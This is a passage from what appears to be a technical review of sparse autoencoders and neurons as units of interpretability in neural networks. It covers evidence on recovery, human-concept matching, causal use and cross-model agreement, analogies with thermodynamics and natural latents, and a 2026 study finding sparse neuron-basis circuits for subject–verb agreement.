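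An SAE may also fail to find the dictionary even when the data determine it. Its encoder computes the code in one simple step, but finding the sparsest code exactly is another NP-hard problem. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery. There are positive results, but their conditions can be restrictive. For example, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Cui and colleagues showed that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions are all at least 90 degrees apart. The triangle meets the angle requirement, but a space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such directions, so 512 neurons could hold no more than 1,024 such features.

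Bricken and colleagues argue that a simple encoder has an advantage because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An MLP layer has much the same form as an SAE's encoder, and neither can solve NP-hard problems. Their argument is a good reason not to judge SAEs only by the best possible recovery, but it does not guarantee that an SAE and the model read the same features.

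### Do latents match human concepts better than neurons?

Since researchers don't know a model's true features, they usually judge a dictionary by how interpretable its latents are. Klindt and colleagues point out that this assumes a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several. If so, a dictionary that separates the mixtures should have latents that are easier to interpret than the neurons.

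In the founding experiment, Bricken and colleagues studied the 512-neuron layer, mostly using their dictionary of 4,096 latents. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from across the whole range of a unit's activation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the strongest. He gave higher scores when he had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the words the unit made more likely to come next. Jermyn scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

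The difference is very large, but it comes from a single judge who was an author of the study. The researchers also excluded 460 latents, about 11% of the dictionary, that were never or almost never active. In addition to the human scoring, they ran an automated test like that of Cunningham and colleagues, using the language model Claude. Its explanations predicted activity significantly better for latents than for neurons. When Claude used the explanations to judge which words a unit would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

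*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the automated test on 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The latents again scored significantly higher on average. Older work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, also favors sparse codes, and it used people as judges instead of a language model. Klindt and colleagues describe a test in which people see several words that score highly on one dimension, plus an intruder, and must pick out the intruder. In a study by Faruqui and colleagues, people succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse codes.

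In the weather model GraphCast, researchers can check latents against weather records instead of written explanations. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on the 512 numbers that GraphCast stores for each point on its map of the globe. They then used the F1 score to measure how well a single latent could detect weather events that people had marked by hand. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

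| Weather event | Best latent | Best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclones | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | above 0.30 for all but one SAE | 0.30 |
| Blocking events (stalled pressure systems) | 0.1 | not given |

Two other latents tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice data.

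The cyclone result is striking, but it gives little evidence about neurons in the strict sense. MacMillan and Ouellette call the 512 numbers neurons, but the numbers have no nonlinearity of their own, and each layer adds its output to them, as in a residual stream. The score of 0.01 is also better than it looks, because there are about 10,000 points without a cyclone for every point with one. Marking the whole globe as a cyclone would score 0.0002, and a detector that caught 90% of cyclone points and wrongly marked 1% of the others would score only 0.018.

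These results support the claim that dictionaries are natural in the sense that they match human concepts better than single neurons or coordinates do. They are weaker evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features, because a model might use features that people find hard to describe. A high interpretability score also doesn't show that the model uses a latent, since a latent could track Arabic script perfectly even if the later layers ignored it.

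### How many neurons does a latent involve?

Bricken and colleagues checked whether several SAE latents simply duplicated the more interpretable neurons, in which case the SAE would add little. One of these latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The latent's direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would almost certainly miss the Arabic feature.

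*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* examined the same question for a whole dictionary. Its author trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. For each latent, he squared the decoder weights and calculated what share of their sum came from the largest few.

- About 92% of latents were dense, meaning that their ten largest neurons accounted for less than 35% of the total.
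- In about 4%, a single neuron dominated.
- The remaining 4% depended mainly on two to ten neurons.

These figures leave out the roughly 60% of latents that were almost never active. A bug also let the lengths of the decoder directions drift, and the author could not rule out that noise made the latents look more spread out than the true features are.

The replication therefore suggests that, at least in a small model, a concept usually needs more than ten neurons. Individual neurons can still be informative. A latent just below the 35% limit could have ten neurons with weights of about 0.19, compared with about 0.02 for a typical neuron in a random direction. Kurtosis, which is high when a few weights stand out from the rest, was also higher for almost all the latents than for random directions. The neuron axes thus remain special even in this dictionary, which supports the view that the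 architecture favours the neuron basis.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar separation in a much larger model. They compared a random sample of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

Bricken and colleagues tried to make dictionaries unnecessary by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once, so that each neuron might represent one feature, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example of four equally common features that never occur together and that each predict a different next word. The network in the example has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron detects only the first feature, the network predicts perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise divides its probability equally among three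 words, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects either of the first two features, the network always divides its probability equally between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. SAEs avoid this particular problem because they are trained to minimise squared error instead of errors in predicting words.

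### Does the model use the latents?

SAE training uses a layer's activations but no information about what the rest of the model does with them. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a latent's effect on the output as an independent test. Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding latents at high values made it write text that fitted their interpretations. These interventions are evidence that the model uses these latents' directions. The evidence is strongest for the few latents the researchers studied in detail, which they chose for being easy to analyse.

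A broader test replaced all the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction with 4,096 latents, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary, which had 131,072. The dictionary as a whole therefore keeps most of the information the model uses for prediction. This does not show that its latents are the right units, because rotating the neuron axes and then rotating them back would preserve 100%.

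The replication's author also points out that the 2,048 neurons in that model write to a residual stream of only 512 numbers, so three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. The proportion is the same in Bricken and colleagues' model. An SAE trained to reconstruct the neurons' activations has to describe this unused variation too, so the author suggests training on the MLP layer's output instead.

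Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream halfway through the model, where this problem doesn't arise in the same form. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionaries were also incomplete, since the model could list every London borough but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

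In their best-known experiment, they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

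These experiments show that pushing the model's activations along a latent's direction can produce a specific, predictable change. They don't show that the model relies on the latent in ordinary use, because the latent never reaches ten times its normal maximum without intervention. They also don't test whether other directions would have the same effect.

Removing a latent that is active at its ordinary strength is a better test of whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed the active latents one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active,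 so activation strength alone would not have identified it. When the question was instead about the team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This is good evidence that the model used these latents in one chain of reasoning, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked and say that other prompts were less revealing.

MacMillan and Ouellette made smaller changes to GraphCast's cyclone latent, multiplying its activation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The predicted storm became steadily weaker or stronger, and all the other cyclones they tested responded similarly. Only the largest increase produced a runaway, physically impossible storm. With moderate changes, the wind still balanced the pressure around the eye, as it does in a real hurricane. The latent therefore does more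 than mark a storm's position. But MacMillan and Ouellette note that the physical consistency might come from the model's ability to repair a disturbed state rather than from the content of the latent.

Together, these interventions support the claim that some latents are natural in the causal sense. They don't establish this for the typical latent, or show that a dictionary's directions are better to intervene on than other sets of directions.

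### Do other networks have the same latents?

The recovery theorems predict that a successful dictionary will find the same sparse features in two networks that store them in different mixtures of neurons, even if the neurons look quite different.

Bricken and colleagues tested this on two transformers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each latent in the first, they found the latent in the second whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic latent correlated at 0.91 with its match. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, since each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron only 512, but this may not explain the whole difference.

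Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, explain why comparing neurons could understate the agreement between networks. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron and another has a neuron that mixes three independent features equally. The best correlation between that neuron and any in the first network is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even though the networks represent the same features. Longon and colleagues prove that the agreement becomes perfect if one can recover the features exactly from both networks. Their proof relies on restricted isometry, which is a stronger condition than uniqueness and requires each network's mixture to nearly preserve the lengths of sparse codes.

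They first tried this on pairs of toy networks, with 64 known features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair did arrange their shared features differently. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised agreement for the 16- and 32-neuron pairs, but lowered it for the 8-neuron pair, whose networks had few features in common.

They then trained pairs of image classifiers, using ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Latents agreed better than neurons at both layers they examined in the vision transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50. At an intermediate layer of ResNet50, latents agreed less well than neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest that this layer contains simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh the benefit of separating features.

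Latents from one network were also generally better than its neurons at predicting the neurons of another. Using latents instead of neurons also improved predictions of brain activity in people looking at photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. But latents from one network predicted the latents of another less well than neurons predicted neurons, perhaps because both SAEs introduced errors.

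These findings support the claim that dictionaries are natural in that they recur across trained systems, though Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that SAE latents sometimes differ between models. The increases in agreement fit the superposition hypothesis, but they don't prove that the SAEs recovered features already present in the networks. Longon and colleagues could not inspect how the real networks arranged their features, and they accept that the SAEs may have constructed new representations that happen to agree better.

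## The comparison with temperature and pressure

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and momentum, yet engineers can predict its pressure from its temperature and density alone. Physicists do not explain a gas molecule by molecule, and by analogy researchers should not explain a network neuron by neuron. Defenders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can accept this, because an SAE latent already summarises many neurons. But the analogy can also count against them, since physicists describe a gas with far fewer variables than it has molecules, while an SAE usually describes a layer with more latents than the layer has neurons.

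A macrovariable such as temperature does more than shorten the description of a gas. It suffices for some predictions, because once we know the temperature and density, further facts about individual molecules hardly improve a prediction of the pressure. It ignores microscopic detail, because an enormous number of arrangements of molecules share the same temperature. It also obeys laws that one can state without mentioning molecules. For an ideal gas,

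$$P = \rho R T,$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $\rho$ is the number of moles per unit of volume, $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is a constant. A weighted sum of the molecules' momenta with randomly chosen weights would be just as short a summary, but collisions would scramble it almost at once, and no useful law relates it to anything else.

### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply this reasoning to AI. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a person's thoughts by adding up the contributions of every neuron. The atmosphere and the brain are complex systems. Each has a huge number of components that interact through weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a few components alone don't have. Hendrycks and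 Hiscott consider modern AI models complex systems too, and conclude that researchers should start from high-level properties instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit into roughly a paragraph. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, they suggest, the model itself could probably be much simpler. This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours. The gas law, for example, is short and describes pressure accurately without giving the position of every molecule.

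Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compression loses edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. But a high-level summary is a compression too, so this objection applies equally to their own approach.

Representation engineering treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the main units of analysis and amplifies or suppresses them to change a model's behaviour. Its proponents point out that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers. This fits the comparison with temperature, since removing a cupful of air from a room leaves the room's temperature unchanged. But several layers could also be duplicating one another's work, which would tell us little about which high-level variables to look for.

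Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize SAEs by citing Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give them lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. This practical failure doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A latent and a representation-engineering pattern both involve many neurons, so Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with SAE researchers mainly about how to find the right patterns. Deciding whether a pattern is a macrovariable or just another weighted sum requires a definition of "macrovariable".

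### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer one. Their "latent" is any unobserved variable in a statistical model, not a unit of an SAE. Suppose a system consists of parts $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over those parts if it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent of one another once we know $\Lambda$:

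$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{j} P(X_j \mid \Lambda).$$

The other, redundancy, is that any single part is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) = \cdots = f_n(X_n).$$

Mediation ensures that $\Lambda$ contains everything the parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. Real systems usually meet these conditions only approximately. For approximate redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell require the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains when we know part $j$, to be at most a small number $\epsilon$. They relax mediation in a similar way.

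Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium, divided into chunks some distance apart. Every chunk has the same temperature, so we can work it out from any of them. Once we know the temperature, studying the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in another. Temperature is therefore a natural latent over the chunks. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the idea, adds a version that compares the same gas at different times. The energy of an isolated gas stays constant, while chaos quickly makes everything else about its earlier state useless for predicting its later one.

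Temperature is a natural latent over large chunks but not over single molecules. At a given temperature, the kinetic energy of a single molecule typically deviates from the average by about 82%, so it gives a very poor estimate of the temperature. For the average over $n$ molecules, the typical deviation is $\sqrt{2/(3n)}$, or about 0.08% for a million of them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes the same point with a coin of unknown bias. Three flips have no natural latent because no single flip reveals the bias, but two batches of 500 flips do have one because either batch gives a good estimate.

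The introduction also describes a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that we can still work out $\Lambda$ when any one part is missing. This form suits distributed representations better, because a concept that involves dozens of neurons could satisfy it even though no single neuron reveals the concept, as long as none is indispensable.

Wentworth and Lorell use the definition to prove a theorem about when two observers share a concept. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe, and divide their observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may use different internal variables, but both variables satisfy mediation. Then Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

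The proof uses the fact that Alice can work out her natural latent from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. If Bob's variable left any doubt about its value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would still share that information after we knew Bob's variable, so they would not be independent. For the other direction, $X_1$ itself satisfies mediation, because once we know $X_1$ we can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. The same is true of $X_2$, so Bob could use either one as his variable. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

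If a network and a person met these assumptions, any human concept that is a natural latent would be computable from the network's internal variables. That would explain why concepts recur across systems, which is one sense of "natural". But the assumptions are demanding. Many systems have no natural latent, and an exact one exists only if the parts always agree on the value of some quantity and are independent given that value. A network trained on text and a person who lives in the world also observe different things.

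Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a basis. Alice's variable could be any function of Bob's, however complicated, so it need not be a direction in his internal state, let alone a sparse one. Natural latents are also defined only up to a relabelling of their values, so temperature and its logarithm count as the same natural latent. When a gas can expand, leak or exchange heat, the natural latent over its chunks includes temperature, pressure and density, but the gas law gives any one of these from the other two. Describing the gas by temperature and pressure is therefore no more natural than describing it by temperature and density.

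A connection to another system can single out one of these quantities. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Near equilibrium they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures and densities, so pressure alone is natural across the pair. If the pistons exchange heat instead, temperature alone is natural. The analogous question for a network would be which quantities from a given layer are used by later layers. Ordinary SAE training does not take this into account.

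### Momentum is a direction and energy is not

A gas with two molecules is enough to show how macrovariables relate to directions. Suppose both have a mass of 1 and move along a line, with momenta $p_1$ and $p_2$. The state is the point $(p_1, p_2)$, just as the values of two neurons are a point in activation space. The total momentum is $p_1 + p_2$, and the kinetic energy is

$$E = \tfrac12\left(p_1^2 + p_2^2\right).$$

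| State | Total momentum | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 12.5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 12.5 |
| (−3, −4) | −7 | 12.5 |

Total momentum corresponds to the direction (0.71, 0.71), because it equals √2 times the state's component along that direction. In a gas of $N$ molecules with equal masses, the direction has the same entry, $1/\sqrt{N}$, for every molecule, so the representation is distributed as evenly as possible. Someone who examined molecules one at a time would learn almost nothing about the total. To that extent, the analogy supports the case for looking at directions instead of neurons.

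Kinetic energy is half the squared length of the state vector, so it depends only on the state's distance from the origin and picks out no direction. Reversing all the momenta flips the sign of the readout along any direction but leaves the energy unchanged. In a gas at rest, a state and its reverse are equally likely, so the energy has zero correlation with any such readout.

Temperature has the same form, since in a simple gas at rest it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Someone who recorded the molecules' momenta and searched for a "temperature direction" would find nothing, although temperature is the standard example of a good macrovariable.

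An SAE trained on those records would do no better. The momenta of an ideal gas at equilibrium follow a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, so any dictionary would have the same average loss as a rotated copy of itself, and training would not favor either one. The recovery theorems for sparse dictionaries don't apply, because the gas's momenta don't meet their assumption that each sample is a sum of a few active directions.

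A network could still represent a macrovariable as a direction. It can square quantities with its nonlinear units, add the squares and store the total along a direction in a later layer. Energy would then be a linear function of that layer's activations, though not of the earlier layer's. The gas example shows only that a macrovariable need not be a direction in the state it describes. The analogy is therefore a reason to look above the level of single neurons, but it doesn't particularly support sparse dictionaries.

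### The animal-drawing model

The comparison became an argument against SAEs in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. John Wentworth urged researchers to look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine what some part of a network does, so that they can rule out the influence of everything else. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability research, including work on SAEs, already looks for descriptions in which few things matter.

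Lucius Bushnaq called SAEs almost the opposite of what Wentworth wanted. Wentworth wanted a low-dimensional summary, which is a fixed set of variables smaller than the original set. Only a few of an SAE's latents are active on any one input, but they differ from input to input, so describing the layer across all inputs takes more variables than the original set contains.

Neel Nanda replied with the evidence for superposition. If an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, the layer seems to hold eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions. Bushnaq responded with a thought experiment.

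A hypothetical transformer draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use those numbers to work out what shapes to draw. They draw a giraffe from the values of these numbers, without using the concept of a giraffe. Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on the later layers would still find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger SAE would add "fat giraffe".

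His guess is plausible given the loss function of a typical SAE. Suppose the fifty variables lie along directions at right angles to one another, and each has strength 1 for a giraffe. Fifty latents, one per variable, can rebuild the state exactly with activations that add up to 50. A single giraffe latent can do the same with an activation of √50, or about 7.1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the giraffe latent if the dictionary has room for it. A design that limits the number of active latents also favours it, because it replaces fifty active latents with one.

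The dictionary could contain thousands of interpretable animals in a fifty-dimensional space, even though the model stores only fifty variables and has no superposition. Nanda's count of interpretable directions would give the same result in this model, so the count alone can't establish superposition. The dictionary would also hide the important fact that the right fifty numbers could make the model draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none.

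Bushnaq says that good summary variables vary independently. A gas always has both a temperature and a volume, and neither can be inferred from the other, so two numbers can describe a huge range of states. Sparse variables, he argues, tend to be partly redundant with one another. Giraffes and elephants are redundant in this way if each drawing shows one animal, because the presence of one rules out the other. But sparse variables can also be independent, as the features were in most of Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments.

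The thought experiment also weakens some of the causal evidence for SAEs. Pushing the drawing model along the giraffe direction would make it draw a giraffe, because the push would move all fifty variables towards a giraffe's values. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent might be a variable that the model uses as a unit, or a preset for several variables that the model uses separately. A better test would change one proposed variable, such as furriness, across many animals and check whether only the fur changes. Combinations that never occurred in training would be especially informative.

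### Sparse tasks with dense variables

The commenter nostalgebraist accepted the thought experiment but doubted that it describes a language model. The drawing model does one thing on every input, while a language model can do an enormous number of things and does roughly one of them at a time. It might have separate variables for the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb, the structure of a piece of code and the politics of an editorial. Giving each variable its own permanent coordinate would take far more coordinates than the layer has. Most of them would be unused at any given time, because variables like an animal's height and a Latin verb's mood are hardly ever relevant together.

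According to nostalgebraist, the model reuses the same coordinates for different purposes in different contexts, which is superposition between tasks. Within a task, the variables may be as dense and as freely combinable as temperature and volume, but the task is rare, so its variables are sparse across the data as a whole. On this view, the aim of an SAE is to separate the tasks from one another, even if each task then needs several latents that are active together.

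Whether an SAE would succeed depends on the size of its dictionary. The sparsity penalty still favours a separate latent for each animal, but that leaves fewer latents for other tasks. In nostalgebraist's example, the SAE can represent animal drawing with either 50 latents that are active together or 1,000 highly specific ones. A dictionary of 10,000 latents has room for 200 tasks at 50 latents each, but only ten at 1,000 each. Leaving a task out increases the reconstruction error, so the SAE may learn the 50 general variables instead.

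This is a good answer to the claim that sparse dictionaries must be the wrong tool for a system with dense variables, but it depends on the dictionary having few latents relative to the number of tasks. In the LessWrong exchange, nostalgebraist concedes that an SAE with a large dictionary and only one task would behave as badly as Bushnaq expects. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had 34 million latents, enough for 34,000 tasks at 1,000 latents each. As dictionaries grow, training favors the general variables less strongly, so a larger dictionary could give better reconstructions while matching the variables the model uses less closely.

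Nobody knows how many tasks a language model has, or where one task ends and another begins, so neither side can settle the matter by counting tasks. The answer also depends on whether language models contain dense or multi-dimensional variables, which has to be determined by experiment. Sam Marks, another commenter, described a related worry that SAEs might detect structure in the data instead of structure the network has learned. He tested this on a network with randomised weights.

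### Neurons are not interchangeable

Physicists can average over molecules because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable. If two of them swap momenta, the energy and total momentum of the gas stay exactly the same. Trained neurons don't have this property. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer adds twice the first value and subtracts the second. It receives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. If the neurons swap values while the weights stay where they are, it receives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. (Swapping the neurons together with all their weights would only renumber them.)

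Averages that treat every neuron alike would discard much of what a network learned in training. A useful summary has to record how much each neuron contributes and with what sign, as the direction of an SAE latent does. In this respect, SAEs suit networks better than the direct counterpart of temperature, which would be the average squared activation of a layer.

Microscopic detail also stops mattering in a gas for a physical reason. Collisions magnify tiny errors so quickly that even an excellent observer soon can do no better than use quantities such as energy. Nothing forces a network to lose detail like this. Researchers can read its weights and activations to full numerical precision and rerun the same computation. Training also favors preserving some rare details that help predict the next word, such as the name of an obscure person mentioned many sentences earlier. Networks may well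 have macrovariables, but researchers have to show this for each network and can't infer it from gases.

### The observer's part in the choice

Temperature is useful for predicting pressure, but useless to someone who can track individual molecules for a billionth of a second and wants to know which two will collide next. How to coarse-grain a system, meaning which details to merge or ignore, may depend on what an observer can measure and wants to predict.

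Wentworth and Lorell's theorem sidesteps part of this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and on how to divide them. For a network, someone has to make that choice. If the parts are distant passages of a long text, the topic is a plausible natural latent, since a reader could identify it from any passage. The grammatical number of a particular noun is not, because most passages don't reveal it. Yet predicting the matching verb requires the noun's number and may hardly require the topic, so a latent that is natural across long passages can omit information needed within a sentence.

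Even with a fixed choice of parts, the right summary can change with the state of the system. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, so they share nothing to summarise. When it is strong enough, most magnets line up, and their shared direction becomes a natural latent that one can read from any large region. A language model might likewise need different summary variables when it switches from poetry to programming, which is close to nostalgebraist's picture of separate tasks.

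Dependence on an observer doesn't make the choice of variables arbitrary. Once someone has decided what to predict, the facts determine whether a summary suffices. A randomly weighted sum of momenta won't predict the pressure, whoever the observer is. For a network, we can reduce the human part in the choice by asking what the later layers need from a given layer, which leads back to the causal sense of "natural". The fourth sense, a match with human concepts, would instead make the human reader the observer, and may lead to different variables.

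### The renormalisation proposal

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) try to make the comparison with physics precise. They propose adapting renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to work out which details of a system matter at which scale. Each step removes the finest details, by averaging over them or leaving them out, and then rewrites the description so that its predictions still match measurements.

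A simple example is a long row of magnets, each of which points up or down and interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form a row of the same kind, with a correlation between neighbours of 0.9², or 0.81. Repeating the step gives about 0.66, then 0.43, then 0.19. A single number describes the row at each scale, and squaring it gives the number for the next scale. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows as they repeat the procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. The correlation here shrinks, so magnets far apart are almost independent.

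The procedure has to suit the system. Greenspan and colleagues point out that if magnets are dropped from a two-dimensional grid in the same simple way, an accurate description of the remaining magnets has to include complicated long-range interactions, which defeats the purpose.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the coarse-graining that a network performs from the coarse-graining that researchers impose on it. Their clearest example of the first is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At high noise levels, only the overall composition of the picture matters, and textures and edges appear later. SAEs are an example of the second, and the size of their dictionary acts as a kind of resolution. A small dictionary may have one latent for scientists, while a larger one has separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If the comparison holds,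 both dictionaries might be correct, like a map of a country and a map of one of its cities. But they don't assume that the scale set by an SAE matches any scale the network uses, and they consider finding out when it does one of the main problems to solve.

Their proposed method would start from a set of features, a scale, and an observable quantity with a permitted error. The observable might be the accuracy of the model's predictions or a measure of some dangerous behaviour. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their importance to that observable, and a limit on the influence of everything left out. In symbols, if $a$ is the network's internal state and $O$ is the observable, the strongest version of the guarantee would be

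$$\lvert O(a+\delta) - O(a)\rvert \le \epsilon$$

for every change $\delta$ that affects only the details classed as irrelevant.

Current SAEs offer nothing comparable. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and even if the average error were small, the unexplained part could still have a large effect on a rare input. The kind of bound Greenspan and colleagues want would settle whether a set of latents is sufficient, even if the latents don't match human concepts.

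The proposal is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. In a physical system, distance or energy provides an obvious scale, and nearby things interact most strongly. Nobody has identified a single such scale in a network, or settled what should count as near. The quantities in a network also have no physical units, so the rewriting step needs some other principle, which is still unknown.

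They also accept that even the coarsest useful description of a network may need a very large number of features. This would weaken the analogy considerably, because much of the appeal of temperature and pressure is that there are so few of them. It would also make the choice of observable more important. A feature that hardly affects a model's average accuracy could still control a rare and dangerous behaviour, so a summary that is adequate for predicting accuracy may leave out what is needed to predict that behaviour.

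## The case that neurons are better units than they seemed

The case against neurons is mainly that they are hard to label, but they could still be good units if a few of them were enough to account for what a model does. In 2026, several research groups tested this in large language models, mostly on the hidden units of MLP layers, which are neurons in the strict sense. Neurons did much better than their reputation suggested on grammar and arithmetic, and much worse on specific phrases.

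### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this preference. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and another 40 to test them.

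To test a circuit $C$, they held every unit outside it at its average value and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured $m$, the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit held at its average. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit held at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit free to vary, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to all the units except the circuit. It should be close to zero, because little of the behaviour should remain without the circuit.

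The result depends heavily on which numbers one calls neurons. Each MLP layer in this model has 14,336 hidden units. A weight matrix called the down-projection combines them into 4,096 outputs, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits had compared SAE latents with these outputs. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, their circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same quality. They found a similar reduction in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

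They suggest that the hidden units do better because they have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. Suppose, for example, that one hidden unit carries the information that the subject is plural, and the down-projection spreads its effect equally over all 4,096 outputs. A circuit made of hidden units would need only that one, while a circuit made of outputs would need about 2,000 to recover half of its effect. Part of the neurons' poor reputation in circuit research therefore came from tests on these outputs, which are not neurons in the strict sense.

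Choosing the units also requires an attribution method, which estimates how much each unit contributes without testing each one separately. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on an altered sentence to its value on the original, and averages the output's sensitivity to the unit over those steps. It is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents.

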